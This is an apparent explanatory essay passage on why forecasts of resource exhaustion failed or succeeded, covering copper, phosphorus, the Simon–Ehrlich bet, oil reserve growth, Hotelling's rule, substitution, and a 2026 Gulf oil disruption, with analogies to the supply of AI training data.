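That index has gone up and down for decades without approaching zero. The International Copper Association (2021), an industry body, used Geological Survey data to put it at 38 years in 1950, 61 in 1975, 26 in 2000 and 40 in 2017. Read as a forecast, the 1950 figure implied that copper would run out in 1988. The index mostly reflects how far ahead mining companies find it worthwhile to look for ore, so it is a poor guide to how much ore exists.

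### The phosphorus peak

Phosphorus seemed a better candidate for a shortage, because crops need it and nothing can replace it. In 2009 Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White applied Hubbert's method to the world's supply. They added the phosphorus already mined to the amount in published reserves, fitted a bell-shaped curve to the total, and predicted that production would peak in about 2033.

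At the time, the Geological Survey credited Morocco with 5.7 billion tons of phosphate rock, the ore that phosphorus comes from. In early 2011 it raised this figure to 50 billion, after the International Fertilizer Development Center reviewed existing literature. The world total roughly quadrupled, to 65 billion tons, although nobody had discovered nearly that much new rock.

Jasinski (2026), in *Phosphate Rock*, now puts world reserves at 73 billion tons and sees "no imminent shortages". Production was 250 million tons in 2025, so the reserves would last about 290 years at that rate. The peak forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2033, but the reserve figure it used was far too low, so its method no longer gives the date it predicted. Morocco holds 68% of the reserves. If all of Morocco's share turned out to be unusable, the remaining 23 billion tons would still last about 90 years at the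 2025 rate.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper, because he thought human ingenuity would more than make up for any depletion. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. According to *A 25th Anniversary Redux*, Simon let them choose any five metals, worth $1,000 in total at 1980 prices. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, in equal dollar amounts. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

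All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich's side paid $576.07, according to HumanProgress in *Luck or insight*. A basket that had cost $1,000 was worth about $424 in 1980 dollars. Simon had taken the riskier side of the bet, because he could win at most $1,000, even if the metals became worthless, while his possible losses had no limit. *Better lucky than good*, a study in financial economics, therefore treats the wager as a short sale, in which an investor sells an asset in the hope of buying it back for less.

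Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested whether Simon would have won at other times. They used yearly prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 to simulate a ten-year bet starting each year. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average real gain of 10.5% per bet. He would also have won 59% of 83 simulated 25-year bets. The decade that Simon and Ehrlich actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

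This is good evidence that the original result proved little, but weak evidence for Ehrlich's view. The 98 periods overlap heavily. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1951 to 1961, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Winning six of ten could easily happen by chance, and a gain of 10.5% over a decade is only about 1% a year. Kiel and colleagues also cite McClintick and Emmett, who found in 2005 that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades and a single bet over the whole century. The writer Hannah Ritchie later checked prices up to 2022, and Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet* reports that the winner varied from decade to decade and that prices changed little over the long run.

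### What prices can show about scarcity

A material's price reflects how hard it is to get at the moment, relative to how much people want it, so the price responds to much besides the amount left underground. Kiel and colleagues list recessions, political upheaval, cartels and speculation among the causes of price changes. Tin, one of the metals in Simon's basket, is an example. An international agreement had held its price up for years, and when the money for that support ran out in October 1985, the price roughly halved, even though there was no more tin in the ground than there had been the month before.

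Pessimists have also misread prices. Meadows and colleagues cited the price of mercury, which had risen 500% in 20 years, as a sign that the scarcest resources were already becoming expensive. Mercury soon became much cheaper, largely because it is poisonous and industries were finding ways to do without it.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects more fundamentally that prices reflect the relative scarcity of resources, not their absolute scarcity. If every resource became harder to obtain at the same pace, their relative prices would not change. This is true, but the bet compared metal prices with general consumer prices, which include rents, haircuts and many other things that contain little metal. If metals had become much harder to extract, their prices should eventually have risen relative to consumer prices.

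A long run of stable prices is therefore decent evidence that a material has not yet become harder to supply. It is weaker evidence about future supply, because traders can only price in a shortage they foresee. In the chromium model, prices stayed low for decades before rising steeply, so Simon would have won a ten-year bet held during those decades.

### Where supply did run down

Some supplies have run out, or nearly so. Peru's Chincha Islands had deposits of guano, or seabird droppings, that were tens of metres deep in places and made excellent fertilizer. From the 1840s Peru exported millions of tons, and by the mid-1870s the best deposits were gone. The birds were still producing guano, but at a tiny fraction of the rate people had mined it.

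Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, declined in a similar way. The catch reached about 800,000 tons in 1968, when foreign trawlers were fishing the stock heavily. By 1992 so few fish remained that Canada closed the fishery. It ended the moratorium in 2024 and set a catch limit of 18,000 tons. A stock that reproduces itself can still collapse if people take from it too quickly.

North Sea oil is a clear case of mineral depletion. In his 2009 article, Sorrell wrote that British oil output had halved since 1999. Such declines usually happen because companies find and develop the few large fields first, and the smaller fields that follow cannot make up for the large ones' decline. Lack of demand does not explain the fall in British output, which stayed far below its 1999 level even though oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014.

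Published reserves gave no warning of this decline. Sorrell noted that Britain's proved reserves had hardly changed since 1988. With reserves constant and output halved, the static index would have doubled, so the North Sea would have appeared to have more years left while it was being depleted. The same index had wrongly suggested that copper was running out.

A fall in output does not prove depletion either. Pennsylvania's production of anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell in almost exactly the symmetrical curve associated with Hubbert, yet plenty of anthracite remains. Deming takes this example from Peter McCabe of the US Geological Survey, who found that demand for anthracite had fallen. In *Energy Resources* (McCabe, 1998), McCabe argues more generally that demand has influenced countries' fossil fuel production more than geology has.

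Prices help show whether output is falling because of a supply shortage or weaker demand. In a shortage, buyers compete for what is left, so the price tends to rise. When demand weakens, output can fall while the price stays flat or drops. This test works best for materials without a close substitute, since a cheap alternative can hold the price down even as the remaining deposits get worse.

British coal production probably fell because of both depletion and competition. Resilience's *The Peak in U.S. Coal Production, LNG Import Issues Key (excerpt)* (2004) cites British coal as fitting a Hubbert curve, but anthracite fits one too. Miners had worked out many of the best seams, and the remaining coal was expensive to reach, as Jevons had expected. The expense reduced production so much because customers could buy oil, gas or cheaper foreign coal. Without those alternatives, Britain would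 probably have gone on mining far more of its own coal, at a higher price.

### How much should past failures count?

This record could be used to estimate a base rate, the share of similar forecasts that came true. Meinert and colleagues imply that the rate is zero, saying that every prediction that a resource would peak or run out by a particular date has been wrong. This is too strong, because Hubbert's date for the US oil peak was right, and some of the forecasts they criticize, such as a peak in copper production by 2040, have not yet reached their dates.

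The forecasts that people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. According to Kiel and colleagues, most environmental economics textbooks tell the story of Simon's victory. Accurate forecasts of depletion are usually too dull to repeat. Jasinski reports, for example, that in October 2025 the US government approved a new phosphate mine in Idaho to replace one that will run out of ore within a decade. Mining companies routinely make forecasts like this, but people don't include them when counting how often predictions of exhaustion fail.

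The famous failures are not independent of one another. All 19 forecasts in the 1972 table came from dividing a known reserve by annual use, so if that method is unsound, they are closer to one failure than to 19. A new forecast that uses the same method deserves little trust. One that starts from an estimate of the whole resource avoids that mistake, though the estimate may still be wrong.

Some warnings may fail because people respond to them. Goff, citing the geologist Friedrich-Wilhelm Wellmer, explains that when reserves fall relative to production, mining companies have a financial reason to explore more. Copper fits this account. Its index fell to 26 years in 2000, prices rose sharply over the next decade, and the index was back at 40 by 2010. A warning made in 2000 would have looked wrong by then, even if it had correctly described what would happen without new investment. But in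 this account companies respond to prices and their own shrinking reserves, and it is much harder to show that a published forecast ever led them to explore more.

Optimists have made bad forecasts too. In 1998 McCabe saw little reason to expect a significant rise in long-term energy prices over the next few decades. Oil cost less than $15 a barrel that year and averaged about $80 in 2010. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who believed in peak oil, guessed too high. In 2005 he bet the journalist John Tierney that oil would average $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* recounts the bet, which Simmons lost.

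The base rate depends most on whether a forecast concerns one source or the whole world. Sorrell wrote that output had peaked and declined in 54 of the 65 largest oil-producing regions, or 83%. At least one of those declines, in the United States, later reversed. But no major mineral has ever run out worldwide. Buyers can turn to another region when one declines, and world supply falls only when there are too few new regions to replace the old ones.

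It is not obvious which of these groups is the right comparison for training data. Sutskever's remark that "we have but one internet" concerns a single source, and single sources often do run down. Ferguson and Levin discuss all the data that companies might one day collect, which is closer to the world supply of a mineral. But oil buyers could switch from one region to another because a barrel from Alaska did much the same job as a barrel from Texas. The good record of world mineral supply can support Ferguson and Levin's view only if data such as scanned archives or recordings of a surgeon's hands can replace web text about as well.

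## Why did oil and mineral reserves keep growing?

Since 1970, miners have extracted more than twice the copper that was then in reserve, yet the reserve has tripled. This is possible because a reserve includes only what companies know about and can extract profitably. It grows when they discover a deposit, learn more about an old one, correct a cautious estimate, get a higher price or improve their methods. Most of these changes can happen at known deposits, where geologists call the increase reserve growth.

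### Discovery

Explorers tend to find a region's largest oil fields early, partly because large fields cover more ground. Sorrell and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of giant fields, those with more than 500 million recoverable barrels. Explorers had found over half of them more than fifty years earlier, and fewer than a tenth since 1990.

A new instrument can interrupt this pattern, as the seismograph did in Illinois, but discoveries now replace less than a third of the oil the world produces. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) that companies have recently discovered slightly less than 10 billion barrels of oil a year. The world produces about 30 billion barrels of crude a year.

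In older oil regions, most additions to reserves come from fields already discovered, as Watkins notes in *Characteristics of North Sea Oil Reserve Appreciation* (2000). In the United States, such fields provided 89% of the additions to proved reserves between 1978 and 1990, according to Sorrell and colleagues.

### Better knowledge of known fields

When a company announces a discovery, it has usually drilled only a few wells and has to infer the size of the field from them. Later wells and seismic surveys may show that the oil extends further or that other reservoirs lie nearby. In a study of 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico, size estimates rose for about half the fields between 1975 and 2002 and fell for a fifth. The increases came mainly from the discovery of new reservoirs within known fields, so some of what is counted as reserve growth is new discovery.

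The American geologist A. I. Levorsen told a United Nations conference in 1949 that an undiscovered pool of oil at best "exists only as an idea in the mind of the geologist". He expected estimates to keep rising as ideas developed. Hubbert called this "essentially metaphysical" and replied that opinions have no influence on how much oil there is. Deming, who recounts the exchange, thinks Hubbert missed the point, because nobody can know the true amount. Hubbert was right about the oil itself, but forecasters have only estimates to work with, and Levorsen was right that those would rise as ideas developed.

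### Cautious first estimates

Some reserve growth comes from reporting rules. Until 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let companies count oil as proved only if it was within range of a well, so their proved reserves grew when they drilled more wells, even in a field they already understood.

Adding up proved reserves makes the total even more conservative. Suppose ten fields each have a best estimate of 100 million barrels and a 90% chance of yielding at least 80 million. Their proved reserves add up to 800 million barrels, but all ten fields are unlikely to fall short at once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 90% chance that the fields will together yield at least 940 million barrels. As production reveals the true amounts, the official total will probably rise well above 800 million, even if nobody finds more oil.

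Jean Laherrère, co-author of the 1998 peak-oil forecast, argued that conservative reporting was the main source of reserve growth in the United States. If that were the general explanation, estimates that companies consider equally likely to be too high or too low should fall about as often as they rise, and so show almost no overall growth. Sorrell and colleagues examined British government figures for North Sea fields, which they considered roughly this kind of estimate. Estimates for the large fields rose by about 50% on average over 27 years, and none fell. Estimates for the smaller fields rose by only 20%, and many of those for smaller fields discovered since 1980 fell.

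They concluded that reserve growth appeared to have added more to world reserves over the preceding decade than new fields had, and that cautious reporting was not the main cause of that growth. One study they cite found that known fields outside the United States gained 171 billion barrels between 1995 and 2003, more than twice what new discoveries added.

The comparison with new fields depends heavily on Middle Eastern figures, which are especially uncertain. In the commercial database that Sorrell and colleagues used, Middle Eastern producers accounted for more than 70% of world reserve growth between 2000 and 2007. The conclusion about reporting is better supported, because the North Sea figures do not have this problem. Still, best estimates that nearly always rise were probably too low to begin with, so caution may explain some of the growth even where no rule required it.

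### Prices, costs and the cut-off grade

Miners rarely extract all the metal in a deposit. They stop at the cut-off grade, the lowest concentration at which selling the metal covers the cost of extracting it.

Suppose a small deposit contains 160,000 tons of copper in three grades of ore, and mining and processing a ton of ore costs $50 whatever its grade. If no copper is lost in processing, 50 tons of the richest ore yield a ton of copper, at a cost of $2,500. Each time the grade halves, the cost of a ton of copper doubles.

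| Grade of ore | Copper in the ore (tons) | Cost per ton of copper, at $50 per ton of ore | Cost per ton of copper, at $25 per ton of ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 1% | 40,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

At a copper price of $4,000 a ton, the cut-off grade is 1.25%, so only the richest ore is profitable and the reserve is 20,000 tons. If the price rises to $6,000, the cut-off falls to 0.83%, the 1% ore becomes profitable too, and the reserve triples to 60,000 tons. If a new process then halves the cost of handling ore, to $25 a ton, the cut-off falls to 0.42% and even the poorest ore becomes profitable. The reserve is now 160,000 tons, eight times its original size, although the amount of copper in the ground has not changed.

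If the price then falls back to $4,000, the reserve shrinks to 60,000 tons. This is still three times the original figure, because the company keeps the cheaper process.

The reserve grows this much only because the poorest ore contains most of the copper. If the richest ore held 100,000 tons and the poorest 20,000, the same two changes would raise the reserve from 100,000 tons to 160,000. Similarly, spending more on text would greatly enlarge the usable supply only if there is a lot of text just below the quality developers now accept.

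Prices seem to affect real reserves in this way. A 2009 study of gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico, which Sorrell and colleagues cite, found that reserves grew more when gas prices were higher and less where deep water made production expensive. But higher prices may not overcome the limit set by the energy needed to extract a fuel. By one estimate, each unit of energy used to extract American oil returned about 100 units in 1930 and about 20 by the mid-1990s. If the return fell below one, extraction would use more energy than it supplied, and could be profitable only if the energy used were cheaper than oil.

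### Hotelling's rule

In theory, depletion alone should raise a resource's price. The economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1931 that, in a competitive market, the scarcity rent of an exhaustible resource (its price minus the cost of extracting it) should rise at the rate of interest.

The rule follows from the choice an oil field's owner faces. She can sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If oil costs $30 a barrel to extract and sells for $50, her profit is $20, which at 5% interest grows to $21 in a year. If she and other owners expect a profit of less than $21 next year, they will sell more now, and the present price will fall. If they expect more, they will hold oil back, and the present price will rise. The present price settles when owners expect to earn the same either way.

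With a constant extraction cost C, a starting price P₀ and an interest rate r, the price after t years is

P(t) = C + (P₀ − C)(1 + r)^t

In the example, the scarcity rent doubles to about $40 after 14 years, and the price reaches $70. The price rises by only about 2.4% a year because extraction cost makes up more than half of the starting price.

Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed the evidence and found that real prices had mostly not behaved this way. In data on eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1990, no price clearly rose over the whole period, though zinc came close. Most of the prices jumped between 2001 and 2007, copper by an average of 26% a year, but that is much too fast for the rule to explain. The results also depend on how inflation is measured. One study corrected for standard indices overstating inflation and found that the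 real price of copper had risen between 1870 and 2000.

Prices stayed flat partly because better technology kept reducing the cost of extraction while poorer deposits were raising it. For American natural gas, a 2001 study estimated that the cost of finding new supplies would have risen by about 22% a year without technical progress. The actual rise was about 2.7%. Unexpected discoveries also reduce the scarcity rent, since owners have less reason to hold back a resource that turns out to be more abundant than expected.

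The rent may also be too small to affect the price much. A study of Canadian nickel put the rent at no more than 5% of the metal's value, when known reserves were about 70 times annual output. Most of the gap between price and cost came from the market power of one dominant company.

The rule performed best for old-growth timber in the Pacific Northwest, where economists can measure the rent fairly directly from logging companies' bids for the right to cut trees. Livernois attributes this partly to the better data. It may also help that people can count standing trees, so there are few surprises about how many remain.

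Livernois also simulated 100 periods in which the rule held but costs fell and reserves unexpectedly increased four times. The first fifty or sixty periods showed no sign of the rule, and the price began rising only later, as it did in the chromium model from *The Limits to Growth*.

Recent historical work offers a different explanation for the rule's poor record. *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics* (2020) re-examines the rule's place in the field using Hotelling's unpublished papers. In *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics*, CNRS, France's national research organisation, summarises the finding as showing that Hotelling did not design the rule for energy and minerals. In any case, an oil company could not have relied on depletion to raise prices steadily. The price rises that made poorer deposits profitable came irregularly, often because of politics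 or surges in demand.

### Recovering more of the oil

Oil companies leave most of the oil in a typical field underground. At first the reservoir's pressure pushes oil to the surface. As the pressure falls, companies pump the oil or inject water or gas to keep it flowing. Some then use more expensive methods, such as injecting steam to thin heavy oil or injecting carbon dioxide, which mixes with light oil and helps it move through the rock.

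Sorrell and colleagues cite an estimate that companies recover about 34% of the oil in a reservoir on average, and as much as 80% in very permeable rock. Raising the worldwide average by one percentage point would add about 80 billion barrels of recoverable oil, so raising it to 50% would add almost 1,300 billion, more than the world had produced by 2007. The IEA thought in 2008 that reaching 50% could take much longer than two decades.

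Some techniques mainly bring production forward. Mexico's Cantarell field, once the second largest in the world by output, peaked in 2003 after its operator injected large amounts of nitrogen to maintain pressure. Output fell by about 70% within a few years. An observer who saw only the rising output could have mistaken faster extraction for a larger supply.

### How tight oil came about

The main techniques behind the recovery in American oil production after 2008 were decades old, although Deming attributes the recovery to new technologies. Geologists had also known about the oil-bearing rock for decades. They had described the Bakken Formation of North Dakota and Montana in 1953 and knew that it contained oil, but the oil sat in pores so small and poorly connected that it barely flowed into an ordinary well.

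Hydraulic fracturing addresses this problem by cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid. Sand in the fluid keeps the cracks open so that oil can flow through them to the well. Companies began to fracture wells commercially in 1949. Horizontal drilling, which became practical in the 1980s, lets a well turn sideways and run through an oil-bearing layer for a kilometre or more, whereas a vertical well would cross only a few tens of metres. The operator can then fracture the rock at many points along the well.

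Companies first combined the two techniques on a large scale to produce natural gas. Mitchell Energy had spent almost two decades trying to extract gas from the Barnett Shale in Texas before it found, in the late 1990s, that fracturing the rock with a cheap fluid made mostly of water worked well. In the next decade, operators combined this kind of fracturing with long horizontal wells, then applied the method to oil.

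The price of oil rose at about the same time, with US crude averaging roughly $26 a barrel in 2002 and $100 in 2008. In 1995, the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover 151 million barrels from the Bakken with the techniques of the time. Its 2008 estimate for the same rock was 3.65 billion barrels, 24 times as much.

High prices probably made tight oil worth attempting, and output then grew quickly because each well was a small project that took weeks or months to complete. A company could drill one, study the result and change the design of the next, and hundreds of companies were doing this at once. When the oil price fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, American output dipped but then grew again at prices well below $100 a barrel, because producers had cut their costs so much. The reserve in the copper example similarly stays above its original size when the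 price falls back.

### What it costs to keep output level

Newly accessible oil also requires continual spending. In a 2025 study of production records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields, the IEA found that a conventional oil field's output falls by an average of 5.6% a year after its peak, which halves it in about 12 years. The largest fields decline by 2.7% a year and small ones by more than 11.6%. About 80% of the world's oil in 2024 came from fields past their peak, according to Engineering News' *Global oil and gas field decline rates are increasing, IEA says*.

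These rates reflect continued investment in the fields. The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world oil output would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade, an average annual loss of 5.5 million barrels a day. Tight oil and shale gas would fall much faster, by more than 35% in the first year and another 15% in the second, leaving about half of the original output.

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said in *Declines in output from existing oil and gas fields have gathered speed* that the industry "has to run much faster just to stand still". Nearly 90% of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone towards offsetting falling output from existing fields. Annual investment was about $570 billion in 2025, so companies were spending roughly $500 billion a year to keep production level.

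Much of the acceleration comes from a shift toward oil from tight rock and deep water. Conventional fields supplied 97% of oil in 2000 and 77% in 2024. In 2010, a halt in investment would have cut output by just under 4 million barrels a day each year. The loss would be larger now, partly because of this shift and partly because the world produces more oil. The decline rate of conventional fields doesn't seem to have changed much. Three studies from 2008 and 2009 put it between 5.1% and 5.8% for large fields that had passed their peak.

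### The conditions for reserve growth

Reserves grew where there was a large resource only slightly lower in quality than the deposits in use, higher prices made it profitable to develop, and companies had a technique that worked and enough time. Regions that lacked one of these conditions did much worse.

The British North Sea had high prices and experienced companies but lacked a large lower-grade resource. American oil shale was an enormous resource, 1,000 billion barrels by Hubbert's estimate, and oil at $100 a barrel gave companies a strong reason to develop it, but nobody has found a way to heat the rock and extract the oil cheaply enough for large-scale production.

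For high prices to increase reserves, they also have to go to producers who can invest. Reserves in West Siberian fields grew much more slowly than in American fields of the same size, and a study that Sorrell and colleagues cite attributes this partly to a lack of investment.

Even with all of these in place, new supply can take a long time. The IEA finds that new conventional projects have recently taken almost 20 years to go from an exploration licence to first production. Companies spend about five years finding the field, eight on appraisal and approval, and six on construction. Tight oil wells are much quicker to complete, but the boom came about six decades after the first commercial fracturing. In the meantime, buyers had to pay the market price, which reached a record in July 2008, before tight oil had added much to supply.

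## How did substitution and slower demand ease shortages?

Instead of waiting for new supply, buyers facing a shortage can use a different material, use less of the same one, recover it from discarded products, or stop needing what it was used for. Each of these has eased a shortage or removed much of the demand for a material, but some of these changes took about two years and others took decades.

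### A different material

After Peru's best guano ran out in the 1870s, farmers relied increasingly on sodium nitrate, a mineral from Chile's Atacama Desert. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the nitrate would run out too, and that wheat would then run short unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the air. Air is 78% nitrogen, but most plants can't use it because its atoms are tightly bonded in pairs.

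In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen to form ammonia at high pressure over a metal catalyst. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened at Oppau in 1913, 15 years after Crookes's speech. When a British blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives as well as fertilizer, the German government paid for more ammonia plants.

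By the early 1930s, factories made most of the world's nitrogen fertilizer. Chile's nitrate output fell from about 2.5 million tons in 1925 to 0.8 million in 1934, and the price more than halved. The Depression contributed, but the fall in both output and price suggests weak demand rather than exhausted deposits, and Chile still mines nitrate today. The shortage Crookes forecast did not happen, largely because chemists learned to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air, as he had urged.

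Substitution is much faster when the alternative is already on sale. In May 1978 rebels invaded the mining province of Zaire, then the largest producer of cobalt. The price of cobalt rose from less than $7 a pound to $25 in about a year, although mining soon resumed. Within a few years, loudspeaker makers switched from magnets containing cobalt to ferrite magnets, which had been available since the 1950s. Jet engine makers found cobalt much harder to replace because they needed alloys that stay strong at very high temperatures.

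### Less of the same material

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts and polishing powders. In 2010 China mined more than 95% of the world's supply. It cut its export quotas by about 40% that year, and in September shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. By mid-2011 the prices of several rare earths had risen roughly tenfold.

One of them, dysprosium, helps magnets keep their strength when hot. Manufacturers used to mix it evenly through the magnet, but it is needed mainly at the boundaries between the tiny crystals that make up the metal. If it spreads in from the surface along those boundaries, a smaller amount gives the same protection. In November 2012, a little over two years after the quota cut, Nissan announced that it had used this technique to reduce the dysprosium in the motor of its Leaf electric car by 40%.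 Prices had already fallen a long way by then. The political scientist Eugene Gholz, who studied the episode in 2014, attributed much of the fall to savings of this kind, along with new mines outside China and smuggling out of China.

Using less of a resource in each product does not always reduce total use. Jevons noticed in *The Coal Question* that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made engines worth installing in many more places. If engines need half as much coal for the same work, total coal use still rises when people use them for more than twice as much work.

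### Recovery from discarded products

Around 1970, scrap supplied a little under half of the lead refined in the United States. The last American smelter that made refined lead from ore closed at the end of 2013, and since then all lead refined in the country has come from scrap, mostly old car batteries. Pollution rules contributed more to this change than any shortage of ore.

Batteries are easy to recycle because each contains several kilograms of lead, and drivers hand in the old one when they buy a replacement. Nobody could recover the lead in petrol, about a fifth of American lead use in 1970, because it left cars through the exhaust.

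Even perfect recycling cannot meet growing demand by itself, because today's scrap consists of things people bought years ago. If use grows by 5% a year and products last 20 years, recovering every gram would supply only 38% of current demand. If products last five years, it would supply 78%.

### When the job disappears

*The Limits to Growth* gave silver a static index of only 16 years. In 1999, photography used about 230 million ounces of silver, roughly a quarter of world demand. Digital cameras then let most people take photographs without film, and by 2010 photography used about 70 million ounces.

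Digital cameras cut photography's demand for silver, but engineers did not develop them for that purpose, so a forecaster who studied only silver mines and prices would probably have missed the change. Solar panels later replaced most of the lost demand, using almost as much silver each year by 2024 as photography had at its peak.

### What makes a resource essential?

In *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal asked whether an economy could manage without a resource altogether. They called a resource essential if output falls to zero without it. In their model, whether a resource is essential depends on the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs, such as machinery. This elasticity measures how far users change the mix of inputs when relative prices change.

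Suppose the price of the resource doubles relative to the price of machinery. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, users cut the ratio of resource to machinery by three quarters, and spending on the resource halves relative to spending on machinery. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio falls by only 29%, and relative spending on the resource rises by 41%. As a resource becomes scarcer, its share of spending therefore falls if the elasticity is above one and rises if it is below one.

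A standard formula for output Y, with machinery K, resource R and elasticity σ, is

Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes Y = √(KR). The table starts from one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output at any elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output with 99% less resource | Output with 99% less resource and 100 times the machinery | Output with no resource and the original machinery |
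|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 25.5 | 0.25 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, each unit of the resource can yield at most two units of output, however much machinery is added. A finite stock therefore supports a finite amount of production, and output must eventually dwindle unless technology improves. At an elasticity of 2, machinery can produce some output without the resource. At an elasticity of exactly one, production always needs some of the resource, but the amount can shrink indefinitely if machinery keeps accumulating. Robert Solow showed in 1974 that, in this last case, a country with a constant population could maintain its consumption forever if machinery had a larger share in production than the resource.

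The ecological economist Herman Daly objected that extra cooks and ovens cannot replace the flour in a cake. This is a good argument against assuming a high elasticity of substitution for a material that ends up in the product, but it is weaker for a whole economy, where people can switch to other products. Elasticity is also usually low over a few months, when people are stuck with the equipment they own, and higher over decades. Past data may be a poor guide to severe scarcity, because users replace a material first where that is easiest. The same difficulty arises in judging whether compute can replace text.

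### A ceiling on the price

In *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973), William Nordhaus introduced the idea of a "backstop technology", a substitute that is expensive but practically unlimited. His main candidate was nuclear power from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. Once a resource costs as much as the backstop, buyers switch, so the price cannot stay above that level.

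The ceiling also affects the price long before anyone uses the backstop. Under Hotelling's rule, the scarcity rent grows at the rate of interest until the price reaches the backstop's cost, B. With extraction cost C and interest rate r, the price n years before the switch is

P = C + (B − C) / (1 + r)^n

Suppose oil costs $30 a barrel to extract, the backstop costs $100 and the interest rate is 5%. Twenty years before the switch to the backstop, oil should sell for about $56. If engineers cut the backstop's cost to $70, the price twenty years before the switch would be only about $45. But the lower price would encourage people to use more oil, which would bring the switch forward.

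Haber's process worked as a backstop for nitrate, but backstops for oil have a less encouraging record. Breeder reactors never became cheap. Companies also hoped to make liquid fuel from oil shale, but Exxon abandoned its large Colony project in Colorado in May 1982, after its estimated cost had risen and oil prices had begun to fall. A forecast that relies on a backstop therefore needs good evidence of the backstop's cost. It must also allow for construction time, since a plant that takes six years to build cannot limit this year's price.

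### Slower demand for oil after 1973

Exhaustion forecasts depend on future demand as well as supply, and many oil forecasters got demand badly wrong. World consumption rose from about 31 million barrels a day in 1965 to 56 million in 1973, or 7.7% a year. From 1973 to 2025, it grew about 1.2% a year on average.

A stock lasts much longer when demand grows more slowly. If a stock would last S years at the present rate of use, and use grows continuously at a rate g, it lasts ln(1 + gS)/g years. With no new discoveries, a hundred years' supply of oil at the present rate lasts 28 years if use grows by 7.7% a year and 66 years if it grows by 1.2%.

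In his April 1977 speech, Carter warned that if oil use kept rising by 5% a year, the world could use up all its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s. Consumption rose by about a tenth between 1977 and 1989, whereas 5% annual growth would have raised it by 80%.

Much of the slowdown in oil demand followed the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the war between Iran and Iraq. Trend (2026), summarising an IEA analysis from September, reports that world demand fell for four years, by around 10% in all, and then grew much more slowly than before. Power companies switched to coal, nuclear energy and gas, and oil's share of the world's electricity generation fell from about a quarter in 1973 to around 3% now. The average new American car or light truck also used about 40% less fuel per mile in 1987 than in 1975.

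Substitution explains only part of the slowdown in oil demand. Recessions reduced demand in the early 1980s, and growth of 7.7% a year would probably have slowed anyway as most families in rich countries acquired cars and heating. But most of the savings from new power stations and more efficient cars lasted after the oil price collapsed in 1986, because owners had no reason to bring back the old equipment.

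### The Gulf disruption of 2026

Forecasters expected a glut shortly before the largest disruption in the history of the oil market. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* for December 2025 projected that supply would exceed demand by an average of 3.7 million barrels a day through 2026. The following February, the US and Israel struck Iran, starting a war. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and attacked tankers there, according to Daily Sabah's *Strait of Hormuz crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever*. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day, a fifth of the world's oil.

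Gulf producers had to close wells because they could not ship the oil. By May they had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, as Zawya's *Global oil supply to plunge below demand this year on Iran war* (2026) reported. World supply losses peaked at 16 million barrels a day, according to TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026), which cites the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook. A mid-June ceasefire soon broke down, and the strait was effectively closed again in early July. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026).

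By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of output, about 27 days of world consumption. Exports had recovered considerably despite continuing attacks, but in October they were still 26% below their pre-war level.

The shortage came from blocked access, not depletion. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August compares each country's output with its sustainable capacity, the level it could reach within 90 days and maintain. In July, Saudi Arabia produced 8.2 million barrels a day against a capacity of 12.1 million, Iraq 2.9 million against 4.9 million, and Kuwait 1.7 million against 2.9 million. Together they could have produced about 7 million barrels a day more from existing fields. A plentiful resource can still be scarce for buyers who cannot reach it, and the same may happen with training text when websites block the programs that collect it.

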